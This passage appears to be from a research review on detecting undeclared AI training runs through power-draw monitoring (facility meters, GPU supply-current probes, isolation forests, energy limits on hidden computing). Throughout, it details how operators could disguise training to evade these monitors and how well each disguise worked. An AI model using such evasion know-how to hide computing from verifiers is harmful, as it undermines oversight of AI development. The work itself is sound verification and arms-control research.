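The only kind of disguise that worked well varied the amount of real computing from step to step. One version hid 55 percent of five-minute windows and another hid 73 percent, both with no loss of speed. A better tracker would recover only some of the hidden windows. Kimpson and colleagues tried a statistic that adds up the evidence from all paths through the spectrum instead of using only the best one, and it raised detection of the stronger version from 28 to 36 percent of windows.

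The any-time test still detected most of these runs over a longer period. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run, it flagged 44 percent of runs with the stronger disguise within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. It flagged every run with the weaker disguise within six hours.

Waiting longer than a day would add little, though. For 25 of the 200 runs with the stronger disguise, the windows scored so close to those of innocent work that the test would not flag those runs however long the verifier watched. The 87 percent is also an average over runs with randomly chosen cadences, not a worst case for the verifier, because the disguise works only at some cadences.

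The tracker also caught every run in the tests where training had a smaller share of the building's power. But small training and fine-tuning jobs used the rest, so these tests do not show how well inference would hide a single run. Better evidence on this point comes from a separate test, in which three classifiers caught training that shared the load equally with unrelated work, although that test left out the smaller background jobs.

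None of these simulations included an energy store large enough to flatten the load, or a synchronized run with a cadence outside the tracker's search range.

### What the operator pays

Varying the work per step costs no chip time, but the model learns less from the same data. The reason is that a larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how to change the weights, and this extra accuracy has diminishing returns. Kimpson and colleagues use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues published in 2018, in which a step on a batch of size B makes a fraction

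B / (B + B<sub>noise</sub>)

of the progress that a step on unlimited data would make. B<sub>noise</sub> measures how much the estimates differ from one batch to another. If a batch is as large as B<sub>noise</sub>, the step makes half of the possible progress. A batch three times as large makes three-quarters of it, so three times the computing buys only one and a half times the progress. Steps of uneven size therefore achieve less in total than equal steps that use the same amount of data.

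Kimpson and colleagues measured the loss by training a language model with 30 million weights on 400 million tokens, with and without the disguise, and calculating how much more data the disguised run needed to reach the same result. The weaker version, which hid 55 percent of windows, needed 267 percent more. The stronger one needed only 93 percent more, and 81 percent after they tuned the training settings separately for the disguised and the ordinary run. An operator would choose the stronger version, since it also needs less extra data, so the upper end of the range in the table does not apply to the best disguise.

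With 93 percent overhead, a run that would normally take 30 days on 10,000 chips needs 1.93 times as much computing. The operator could run the same chips for about 58 days or use 19,300 chips to finish in 30. Either way, the total rises from 7.2 million chip-hours to 13.9 million. If a chip-hour costs $2, the disguise adds about $13 million.

That is a serious drawback for a company that competes on cost, but perhaps not for a government that badly wants the model. The extra four weeks also give the verifier more time to learn about the run in other ways, such as from a whistleblower.

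The 93 percent figure may not hold for large runs. A model with 400 billion weights is more than 10,000 times the size of the one in the test. The formula also did not predict the small-scale result very well, giving 163 percent for the version where the actual figure was 267 percent. B<sub>noise</sub> and the batch size both vary between runs, so the figure could be higher or lower in a large one.

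If training speed falls by a fraction s, the run takes 1 / (1 − s) times as long. The losses that Gargiulo and Kulp measured, 28 to 69 percent, therefore mean 39 to 226 percent more time, and the 30-day run would take between 42 and 98 days. They measured the loss on four of their 17 models, and always relative to full fine-tuning. Training fewer parameters is normally faster than full fine-tuning, so the operator loses even more speed than they measured.

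Rahman and Tajdari conclude that mixing in other work or idle time would not be economic for the largest models. This may well be true, but their experiments do not establish it, because they did not measure how much their disguises slowed training.

### Does the energy of training give it away?

Rahman and Tajdari also argue that physics limits how well training can be disguised, because training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, and so about three times as much energy. An operator can change when it uses this energy, but cannot avoid using it without giving up the weight updates that define training.

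Training takes three times as much computation per token as inference, but a power meter does not measure the number of tokens processed. An operator can make training use as much energy as inference by processing a third as many tokens.

A verifier with a trustworthy token count could use the argument, but would also need to know how the operator serves its requests. The factor of three applies when inference processes many tokens at once, as in prefill. Decode can be far less efficient. To serve a single request with a model that has 7 billion two-byte weights, an H100 has to read all 14 gigabytes of them for each new token, which takes about 4.2 milliseconds. At 350 watts, this uses about 1.5 joules per token. Training takes about 42 billion operations per token. At 700 watts and 400 trillion operations a second, this uses about 0.07 joules, or one-twentieth as much. If 100 requests share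 each reading of the weights, decode uses only about 0.015 joules per token, and training again uses more energy.

Even if energy use does not reveal the type of hidden computing, it could still limit the amount. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues tested this idea on A100s, assuming that the verifier has a perfect meter and knows that the declared work really ran in the declared number format. However, the energy per operation on one A100 varied by a factor of 13.5 between number formats and by a factor of almost two depending on the values in the data. Fixing the format leaves the variation from data values, so the operator can still run the declared work with unusually little energy and use the remainder for something else.

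One study compared pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work. The most work hidden was equal to 41 percent of the operations the chip could have performed at full speed in the declared format. The study's upper limit for the worst case is 116 percent, which can exceed 100 because the hidden work may use a faster format than the declared work.

The upper limit probably overstates how much work an operator could hide. It assumes that every quantity the verifier cannot see takes the value that helps the operator most, all at once. It also assumes that hidden work uses only as much energy per operation as multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. Real language-model calculations in the same format used about five times as much. With this more realistic figure and several further checks, the limit fell to 5.9 percent. One of those checks requires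 an independent reading of the chip's clock speed, which no verifier can obtain today.

### Who gains as both sides improve?

The on-chip study has the most encouraging results for the verifier. In every round, the forest detected all of the disguises it had examples of. It also tended to get better at detecting disguises it had no examples of, until the operator gained inside knowledge. When the operator spread disguised training over up to eight GPUs, the forest still detected at least 99.6 percent of it. The chips have to exchange data during training, which gives the operator more to conceal.

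The disguises that worked best against sensors at the chip are also of limited use for building a new frontier model, because they involved LoRA, which only adapts a finished model. Training a large model from scratch requires updating all of its weights. The disguise that worked against the facility meter does update all the weights, so it doesn't have this limitation.

A second sensor can also detect some disguises. When Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer's power use with a smart plug, the parts other than the GPU drew about 70 to 80 watts during ordinary work, but 180 to 230 watts during four kinds of disguise that kept the main processor busy. The GPU's own readings did not show this increase.

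But the same researchers wrote the disguises and labeled the examples in these studies, which gave the verifier an advantage a real one would lack. A real verifier can collect examples only of disguises it has caught or thought of. An operator with a new disguise may need it to work only once, for the month or two a training run lasts.

The simulated operators were also weaker than a government or a large AI company would be. Rahman and Tajdari wrote their disguises in PyTorch, a standard software framework, and did not try rewriting the low-level programs that run on the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four fixed disguises on a single chip. Kimpson and colleagues assumed an operator who knows the detector and its threshold, but they applied each disguise on its own and searched only a limited range of versions. The operators in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* did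 not adapt to the detector.

No team has yet given skilled engineers a large cluster, a generous budget and several months to defeat a working monitor. Rahman and Tajdari call for more rounds in which the evader knows the classifier, to find out whether the defender keeps improving or the evader can always win, and how much performance evasion sacrifices.

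## Is it easier to check declared work than to recognize hidden work?

A verifier can use a classifier trained on labeled examples to test whether a workload is training. If the verifier knows what the operator has declared, it can instead test whether the workload matches the declaration. This requires examples only of permitted work, whereas recognizing training requires examples of training and of the disguises an operator might use.

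This approach depends on a rule that operators must declare everything their chips run. An operator then has to explain any departure from the declared work, whether or not the chips were training a model.

### Why a recorded baseline is harder to imitate

Scher and Thiergart suggested recording the chips' power draw during an approved job because they saw two problems with ordinary classifiers. A classifier built on the verifier's own machines may have to judge models, software and chip designs that differ from the verifier's. The operator can also slow training until it resembles inference. In their example, training uses 40 percent of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20 percent, so running training at half speed would make the two use the same share.

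Hidden training is harder to disguise when there is a recording of the approved job, because it has to look like that job on that cluster, not just unlike training. Scher and Thiergart expected a large share of AI chips to run a small number of common inference workloads, which would keep the number of recordings manageable.

Baker and colleagues describe a variant in which the verifier runs the declared workloads on its own secure cluster of similar chips and records the signatures there. This would give the operator less opportunity to interfere with the recording, but the signatures would have to carry over from the verifier's cluster to the operator's. They also warn that the verifier's chips might contain a hidden backdoor.

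### The same choice in warhead inspections

Arms-control researchers face a similar choice when designing ways to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead. Yan and Glaser compare two approaches in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. In the attribute approach, inspectors test for properties that any warhead should have. One system designed in Russia checked for more than 2 kilograms of plutonium with a suitable mix of isotopes. In the template approach, inspectors record the radiation from a warhead they believe is real and compare later objects with that recording. Researchers generally consider templates harder to cheat and think they work best when there are many items of the same type, while attributes suit a varied collection.

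The comparison itself can be simple. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, reduce the radiation to counts in 12 energy ranges and calculate

χ² = Σ (N<sub>i</sub> − T<sub>i</sub>)² / T<sub>i</sub>

where N<sub>i</sub> is the measured count in each range and T<sub>i</sub> is the count in the template. With a pass mark of 30, chance variation would make a genuine item fail about once in 1,000 measurements. A 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball passed all 100 of their tests comfortably. Real warheads of one type differ somewhat in age and manufacture, so the two countries would have to negotiate the pass mark. Tewell (2014), in *Template Measurement Approach*, a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, adds that choosing it well requires measurements of many matching and non-matching items.

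Yan and Glaser think the most fundamental problem is confirming that the reference warhead is real. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests taking the reference warhead at random from a deployed missile during a surprise visit. That warhead is probably real because the country relies on its deployed warheads for deterrence.

A surprise recording of an AI service would give weaker assurance. The presence of real customers would show that the chips were doing inference, but the same chips could also be training a model. A chip's power draw also changes with every request, while a warhead's radiation changes very little from day to day.

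### How an isolation forest finds unfamiliar work

Tom Kimpson tested the idea on an AI chip in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026). He found no earlier experiment that had checked declared work with a sensor outside the chip. He fitted his detector, an isolation forest, only to windows of permitted work.

Like a random forest, an isolation forest contains many decision trees, but its examples have no labels and the software chooses the questions at random. In the procedure *RIFT* (2026) describes, the software picks a random feature at each branch, then a random cutoff between that feature's lowest and highest values among the windows there. It keeps splitting until every window is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth. Unusual windows tend to end up alone after fewer splits because, as *Malicious Overtones* (2019) explains, anomalies are "few and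 different".

Suppose one feature is the share of the signal below 200 hertz. In the permitted windows it ranges from 20 to 30 percent, but nearly all of them lie between 24 and 26. A random cutoff within the full range has an 80 percent chance of falling outside that narrow band, where it separates a few unusual windows from the rest. A window at 21 percent is therefore likely to be alone after a few cutoffs, while one at 25 percent takes many more to isolate.

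The standard score for a window is

s = 2<sup>−h/c</sup>

where h is the average number of questions needed to isolate it and c is the number expected for a typical window. A typical window scores 0.5, and a score closer to 1 means that the window was easier to isolate. Kimpson used 500 trees. With his software's default settings, each tree uses 256 of the 680 permitted windows, which makes c about 10.2. A window that takes 6.9 questions then scores 0.63, and one that takes 5.1 scores 0.71.

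The score has a ceiling because every cutoff lies within the range of the permitted windows. In the example, a window at 60 percent falls on the same side of every cutoff as one at 31 percent, so it scores no higher. This probably explains why open training, hidden training and non-AI work all had similar scores in Kimpson's tests. The forest can detect unfamiliar work but can't identify what kind of work it is.

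### Setting the alarm

Kimpson set the verifier's threshold using separate recordings of permitted work from another day. He scored 340 windows from these recordings, half decode and half idle, and chose 0.629, the score that 5 percent of the windows exceeded.

On the test day, 0.6 percent of permitted decode windows and 0.1 percent of permitted idle windows exceeded the threshold, fewer than expected. The idle recording used to set the threshold happened to have unusually high scores, which raised the threshold. There would probably have been more false alarms if that recording had resembled the idle periods on the test day.

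Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm when three of five successive windows exceed the threshold, and ends it after five in a row that do not. Each window lasts five seconds and a new one begins every second, so flagging even 0.6 percent of them would mean about 22 flagged windows an hour. Requiring three filters out isolated windows that barely cross the threshold, but it gives less protection against a brief, strong disturbance, because the windows overlap and the same disturbance appears in five of them.

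### Results on one chip

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 with the same type of external probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used, but at about 200,000 readings a second. All the AI work used a language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was prefill, decode and idle time. He hid training in five ways: alternating it with inference, running it beside inference, varying the timing of its steps, padding the steps, and lowering the chip's power limit.

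The forest flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained prohibited training, including every window in which training ran beside inference. It was given no examples of training or of any disguise. However, Kimpson measured these rates on the recordings he used to develop the method. Only the false-alarm and continuous-monitoring results come from the separate test day.

On that day, he inserted short episodes of training, lasting from 5.1 seconds to four minutes, into declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 complete episodes. Forty-seven of them began while an alarm was already on, probably because the alarm from the previous episode had not yet ended. Among those that triggered a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds. All the episodes alternated training with inference, so they do not show how quickly the monitor would detect the other disguises.

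Kimpson also ran a classifier fitted to examples of training and disguises from the same chip. The table shows both methods' results on work that contained no training.

| Work on the test day | Hours | Alarms from the check on declared work | Alarms from the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, declared | 0.475 | 0 | 3 |
| Idle, declared | 8.35 | 1 | 0 |
| Non-AI work, undeclared | 0.95 | 4, lasting 99.8% of the time | 0 |

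Both methods were correct about the non-AI work. The classifier did not flag it because it was not training, while the other method raised an alarm because the work had not been declared.

The overall false-alarm rate, one in 8.8 hours, is weak evidence of how often a busy chip would trigger false alarms, because the chip was idle for almost 95 percent of that time. Only 0.475 hours, or about 29 minutes, was declared inference, and none of it was prefill. If a monitor raises no alarms in T hours, the true rate could be as high as 3/T per hour, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For 0.475 hours, that upper limit is 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day.

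Even the low false-alarm rate for idle chips could be a burden in a large data center. If one false alarm per chip every 8.35 hours were typical, 10,000 idle chips would produce about 1,200 an hour.

The margin between declared and hidden work was also thin. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and hidden work between 0.66 and 0.71. The ranges overlapped only in the first window of each decode run, which suggests that the start of a run differs slightly from steady decoding.

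The best disguise ran training and inference side by side without pausing either. Its lowest score was 0.658. Kimpson estimated that chance variation in his recordings could have put the threshold as high as 0.641, which is 0.017 below that score. With the default settings, this gap corresponds to less than half a question per tree. An operator who adapted its disguise to this forest might lower its score by that much.

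Signatures can also change from day to day. In a smaller experiment, Kimpson fitted references to ten windows from about four minutes of a single decode run. On average, these references flagged 29 percent of decode windows from other days, compared with 11 percent of the other windows from the same run. They were much smaller than the main reference and used a different rule for flagging, so the 29 percent does not predict the rate for a full system. But the result suggests that a verifier cannot rely on one short recording.

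### Recording a trustworthy reference

An incomplete or contaminated reference can make the check fail without warning. A verifier therefore cannot take a lack of alarms as proof that the monitor works, and has to control how the reference is made.

The most important safeguard is for inspectors to witness the recording and read the code to confirm that the chips run only the declared work. The operator could keep sensitive data private by using harmless data during the recording. Inspectors would still learn valuable secrets, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site for a time, with limited contact with their home country. They also acknowledge that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they read is the code that is running. Kimpson recorded his own honest runs, so his experiment did not test this safeguard.

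Inspectors should also record the work in several sessions on different days. Kimpson's main reference combined recordings from different days, and with it the forest flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows across five runs. Three of those runs were part of the reference, but the forest also did well on the other two.

Before relying on the monitor, the verifier should test it with new recordings of every declared workload to see how often it would raise false alarms.

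The verifier also needs to test the monitor on known training runs to confirm that it reacts. Ordinary training is a fairly easy test because it differs so much from inference. A monitor that catches it could still miss a well-disguised run, so Kimpson recommends test runs that look as much like the declared work as hidden training might. The verifier therefore needs some examples of hidden training, even though it does not train the forest on them. The operator would also have to let inspectors run these tests on the monitored chips.

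### Could a busy operator declare its work finely enough?

Kimpson's operator had one model and three kinds of declared work. Without prefill in the reference, the forest flagged every prefill window, even though these windows came from inference with the same model on the same chip. With prefill included, one forest could accept all three kinds. An operator therefore needs a recording of each declared workload, but can use one detector for them all.

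The number of recordings could grow quickly. If a company serves 20 models on three types of chip, and inspectors record prefill and decode separately, there are 120 workloads to record. Kimpson's typical recording lasted about 14 minutes, so three sessions for each workload would take 84 hours. This seems manageable, but only if one recording works for every chip of the same type, which he did not test. Each new model would need more recordings, and so might a major software update.

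Real services also mix prefill and decode in proportions that change with demand. Scher and Thiergart were unsure whether even the same model would have the same signature on 16 chips as on 128. A verifier could define each workload broadly to allow for this variation, but that would mean accepting a wider range of signals and might leave more room for hidden training. Narrow definitions could cause constant alarms during ordinary changes in demand.

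Declared work is even harder to check when it includes permitted training. Full fine-tuning uses the same calculations as training from scratch, so a prohibited run might also match a reference that includes fine-tuning. The check is probably most useful on chips where the agreement allows no training.

This method works poorly for open-ended experiments. AI agents may create a new workload every few minutes, and inspectors cannot record the signature of a program that does not exist yet. Like warhead templates, it works best when there are many examples of the same thing.

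The operator could instead log each experiment and declare it afterward, and the verifier could re-run a random sample on trusted chips. Re-running declared work also tightens the limit that Kimpson and colleagues calculated for hidden computing. If the verifier knows overhead such as cooling exactly, their formula is

hidden operations ≤ declared operations × (r<sub>high</sub> − r<sub>low</sub>) / r<sub>hidden</sub>

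where r<sub>high</sub> and r<sub>low</sub> are the highest and lowest plausible energy costs of a declared operation, and r<sub>hidden</sub> is the lowest possible cost of a hidden one. If a declared operation might cost anywhere from 1 to 2 units of energy and a hidden one costs 1, the operator could hide as many operations as it declared. If re-running the work narrows the range to between 1.5 and 1.6 units, the limit falls to a tenth of the declared amount. But inspectors might have to re-run many different experiments to get such a narrow range for all of them.

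A verifier could also check declared work against network records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier store a timestamped digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data center. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches those fingerprints. This method requires no library of power signatures, but the operator would have to keep enough information about each experiment to account for its traffic.

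An agreement could also confine experiments to a separate group of chips, where inspectors have regular access to the code, and use the power check on the chips that serve customers. The power check would cover less of the total computing as the share used for experiments grew.

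## What would an alarm prove to an inspector?

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if undeclared training is rare enough. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flagged 98.9 percent of training and 3.06 percent of other work. Suppose a verifier applies it to 10,000 runs, of which 100 are undeclared training and 9,900 are other, permitted work. It would flag about 99 of the training runs and about 303 of the others, so only about one alarm in four would be correct.

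| Undeclared training runs among 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 10 | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| 1 | 1 | 306 | 0.3% |

In the laboratory, 97 percent of the classifier's alarms were right, largely because 867 of the 1,404 runs in the dataset were training. A verifier can correct for the difference with

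odds of training after an alarm = odds before × detection rate / false-alarm rate

For this classifier, an alarm multiplies the odds that a run is training by 98.9 / 3.06, or about 32. If one run in 100 is training, an alarm raises the odds from 1:99 to about 1:3.

The score behind the alarm needs the same correction. Rahman and Tajdari call it a calibrated probability of training, but it can be calibrated only for a mix of work like the one in their dataset. If a score of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance of training in that mix, it means about a 5 percent chance in a mix where one run in 100 is training.

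Error rates in the field may differ from the laboratory rates used for these figures, because the dataset contains no inference for many users at once and a real operator may disguise its training. If disguises cut the detection rate to 43 percent, as in the study's hardest case, about one alarm in eight would be correct and 57 of the 100 training runs would go undetected.

An alarm is much stronger evidence when the false-alarm rate is lower. The test that Kimpson and colleagues use to combine windows over a day has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run, or about ten false alarms in 9,900 innocent runs. Even if the test caught only 87 of the 100 training runs, nine alarms in ten would be correct. But the 0.1 percent rate comes from simulated facilities, and a real one may have innocent jobs that look like training every day.

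The absence of an alarm can also mislead. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* used 340 windows of permitted work to set its monitor's alarm threshold. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to that set stopped the monitor from detecting any of the disguised run that was hardest to detect. The monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training, so testing it with a known, ordinary training run would not have exposed the problem.

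### What each kind of alarm establishes

The detectors respond to different things, so an inspector has to know which one raised the alarm.

| Detector | What an alarm establishes | Innocent work that could cause one |
|---|---|---|
| Line tracker on a facility meter | Power has a persistent rhythm between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz | Batch inference, some scientific codes, control equipment |
| Classifier using on-chip readings | The readings resemble its examples of training more than its other examples | Work unlike any of the examples |
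| Classifier using an external probe | Fast changes in current resemble those in its examples of training | Prefill, if the examples lack it |
| Check on declared work | The current differs from recordings of the declared work | New software, or any undeclared job |

None of these alarms shows that anyone trained a model. A program could run the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer update, then discard the new weights at every step, so the model never changed. The check on declared work flagged every window of such a run on a real H200. Kimpson and colleagues give a general reason why no detector can avoid this. If two programs produce the same power traces with the same probabilities, any rule based on the trace will flag both equally often. A faster sensor would not help, because the program does perform the update.

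They add that an operator with something to hide has no reason to run such a program, since it would only attract attention. That seems right for a single alarm, but an operator might still benefit from repeated innocent alarms if they made inspectors slower to respond to later ones.

An inspector also can't learn much from an alarm about which model is being trained. The tracker can estimate the cadence of training steps, but many models could share it. If 16,000 chips each sustain 400 trillion operations a second and complete one step per second, each step takes 6.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, this could be a model with 400 billion weights and batches of 2.7 million tokens, or one with 70 billion weights and batches of 15 million.

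The agreement determines whether the run is permitted, and many proposals limit the total number of operations. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The 16,000 chips in the example would take about six months to reach that total. If an alarm came at the end of the first day, the run would have completed about half a percent of that total, and the power trace could not show whether the operator meant to continue.

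### Known false triggers

Inspectors can identify the causes of some false alarms in advance. The A100's power-management cycle, at 0.31 to 0.45 hertz, lies inside the tracker's search range. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated a similar cycle at 0.4 hertz, three classifiers each labeled every trace as training. An inspector can easily test for the real cycle, because it disappears when the chip is idle or under constant load. Periodic batch inference is harder to rule out, because its rhythm comes from the computing itself.

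Physicists who search for gravitational waves have long had the same problem. A spinning neutron star that is slightly uneven should emit a faint wave at an almost constant frequency for years, but electronics at the observatory can produce a similar signal. *Identification and mitigation of narrow spectral artifacts* (Covas, Effler and colleagues, 2018) lists the frequencies of these false signals, called instrument lines, so that other physicists can discard candidates that coincide with them. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier keep a similar list for each data center.

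The rules for adding a line to the list are strict. *Narrow spectral artifact investigation and mitigation in LIGO data* (Goetz, Neunzert and colleagues, 2026) describes how LIGO, which has US observatories at Hanford and Livingston, compiled its latest lists. Software marks every peak in the average spectrum, and people check the marks by eye. A single peak goes on the "vetted" list only if staff have found its source and confirmed that the peak appears when the source is on and disappears when it is off. A group of more than five evenly spaced peaks also qualifies, because no known process would make a neutron star emit at that many frequencies. Everything else stays on an "unvetted" list, even if it is very strong or appears at only one observatory, and physicists should not use that list to dismiss a candidate.

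The vetted lists contain 2,399 lines at Hanford and 449 at Livingston, covering 17 and 6 percent of the frequencies between 10 and 2,000 hertz. Finding the sources can take years. One family of lines at Hanford, spaced about 30 hertz apart, came from three video cameras recording at 29.97 frames a second. Staff used a portable magnetometer to trace the lines to an electronics rack. The peak vanished when they disconnected the cameras' power supply and returned when they reconnected it. They found this source only at the end of a two-and-a-half-year observing run, even though they had full access to their own equipment. A verifier would have less access, and the equipment's owner would be less cooperative.

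The larger difference is that an operator who knows the list can move its training cadence into a listed band, while a neutron star cannot change its frequency to avoid detection. If the verifier ignored everything from 0.31 to 0.45 hertz, it would lose three of the tracker's 23 frequencies and could miss the main peak of a run at 0.4 steps per second. The run's weaker peaks at 0.8 and 1.2 hertz would remain visible unless the list covered those too.

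LIGO and its partners also publish their catalogue, which gives each line's frequency, width, time of occurrence and, where known, suspected source (*Open Data from LIGO, Virgo, and KAGRA*, 2026). A verifier would do better to keep its list secret, but the operator owns the hardware and can measure most of the lines itself. The verifier would therefore be safer using the list to decide what to check first after an alarm than using it to discard alarms automatically.

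### How much computing could be hidden?

Identifying the kind of work a chip is doing takes different measurements from finding out how much it is doing. The line tracker ignores the overall level of power, so a run on 1,000 chips in a small building can get the same score as a run on 100,000 in a large one. Total energy does depend on the amount of computing, but the meter reading is the same whether a kilowatt-hour is used for training or inference.

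In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues express hidden work as a share of the operations that the chip could perform at full speed in the declared number format. It has to satisfy two limits at once:

energy limit = h × (r<sub>high</sub> − r<sub>low</sub>) / r<sub>hidden</sub> + overhead

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, and γ is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared work's. The r terms are the energy used per operation. On an A100, declared operations on 16-bit numbers use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, depending mostly on the data. Hidden operations on 8-bit numbers use as little as 0.51 picojoules and run twice as fast. The overhead term is 0.26 because the chip's non-arithmetic power use could fall anywhere within a 41-watt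 range.

Declaring more work lets the operator disguise more energy use but leaves less chip time for hidden work. The worst case for the verifier is where these two limits meet, at h = 0.42. The energy limit there is 0.42 × 2.14 + 0.26 = 1.16, and the capacity limit is 0.58 × 2 = 1.16. This is the 116 percent upper limit for a verifier that has only a meter and knows the declared format.

Re-running the declared work lowers this limit, and further conditions lower it more. Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it.

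| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper limit on hidden computing |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 116% |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 34% |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as the language-model layers tested | 7.1% |
| The chip was in use throughout, so it never had the low overhead of a cold chip | 5.9% |

The fall to 34 percent assumes that the verifier's chips and the operator's differ by only 0.05 picojoules per operation. That is plausible for chips of the same model, because in tests on three more A100s the energy per operation agreed to within 2 to 3 percent. A difference of 0.2 picojoules, which might occur between chips from different manufacturers, would put the limit at 54 percent. Re-running the work leaves the limit at about 100 percent without a trustworthy reading of the operator's clock speed,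 which no verifier can yet obtain.

An operator training a frontier model would probably not use 8-bit numbers. If the hidden work also has to use 16-bit numbers, the limit on hidden work is 66 percent without re-running and 23 percent with it. Kimpson and colleagues measured single cards and give no formula for a whole facility, where an operator could spread declared work across chips in whatever way hid the most. If the same shares held for 10,000 A100s, hidden work would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 18 months at the 66 percent limit and in more than four years at the 23 percent limit. A weak limit per chip can therefore still be useful if the prohibited run is very large compared with the site's computing capacity.

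### What else the sensor reveals

A verifier who wanted fewer ambiguous alarms could ask for more detailed readings, but these would also expose more of the operator's secrets. *BarraCUDA* (2023) traces this kind of leak to research in the 1990s, when cryptographers recovered secret keys from the physical emissions of smartcards. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), Maia, Xiao and colleagues applied the idea to AI by placing a $3 magnetic sensor on a GPU's power cable and recording the signal while a neural network answered a single query. Because a network runs its layers one after another, they could work out the sequence of layers and their settings. They needed to know the size of the input but not its content.

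*BarraCUDA* went further and recovered a network's weights from the electromagnetic emissions of edge GPUs, small chips for use outside data centers. Gargiulo and Kulp cite several newer attacks. Two papers from 2026 recovered information about neural networks from GPU emissions, in some cases at a distance. Other work reconstructed users' text from records of which weights a mixture-of-experts model used. Those weights depend on the token, so the record contains much of the information in the text. A probe on a supply cable would first have to recover that record from the current, which Gargiulo and Kulp did not attempt.

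How often the sensor must take readings depends on what the verifier wants to know. One reading every few minutes is enough to confirm that a hall is switched off. A few readings per second can reveal the rhythm of a large training run. The slowest version that Gargiulo and Kulp tested for recognizing fine-tuning on one chip took tens of thousands of readings per second.

The amount of raw data limits how much information can leak. A facility meter that takes ten 16-bit readings a second produces 160 bits a second for the whole building, while a probe that takes ten million produces a million times as much for a single chip. Each facility reading also combines the power use of thousands of chips, and a server can generate several tokens in the tenth of a second between readings, so it is hard to see how anyone could recover a user's text or a model's weights from the meter's data.

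Coarse readings can still be commercially sensitive. They may show when a large run starts and ends, how often it fails, how quickly it completes each step, and the demand for the company's inference service. A competitor might use them to predict when a new model will be released. Kimpson and colleagues did not test what information their proposed meter would leak.

The verifier could limit what the monitoring reveals by computing the score inside a sealed device that reports only whether there is an alarm, but inspectors would have no trace to examine afterward. As a possible compromise, the device could keep an encrypted copy of the trace that the operator and the verifier can open only together. Both sides would have to trust the device, and the agreement would have to specify what happens if the operator refuses to open the copy.

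### What the inspector does next

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards. Inspectors must investigate an anomaly, but it does not prove a violation. The operator may have a legitimate explanation, such as a mistake or a necessary change to the declared work.

The easiest step is to compare the alarm with the operator's job logs. If a batch inference job began just before the alarm and ended with it, that job is a likely cause. The operator should submit its logs, or digital fingerprints of them, before it learns of the alarm, so that it cannot make up an entry to explain it. In the example of 10,000 runs, inspectors would have about 400 alarms to examine. If the logs ruled out nine-tenths of the false alarms and none of the real ones, about 130 would remain, of which three-quarters would be real.

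Inspectors can then question the operator and test its answer. If the operator blames a batch job, it can pause the job while the meter records, much as LIGO's staff disconnected the cameras. If the rhythm stops when the job pauses and returns when it resumes, the explanation becomes more likely, though the operator could have paused and resumed hidden training at the same moments.

Re-running the job on trusted chips is a stronger test. The job should produce the same results as before and a similar power trace. Inspectors also need to check that the job accounts for the time and energy the operator's chips used, because hidden training may have run alongside it.

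Only records from inside the computer, such as the weight fingerprints in Shavit's scheme, can show whether a model changed. The fingerprints would keep changing during real training but stay the same if a program discarded its updates. The operator's training transcript could then show which model was trained and how much computing the run used.

If an alarm remains unexplained, its consequences depend on what the agreement prohibits. If the agreement bans only certain training runs, inspectors still need further evidence, such as the weights, the code or a witness. If it requires operators to declare everything their chips run, unexplained work is already a breach.
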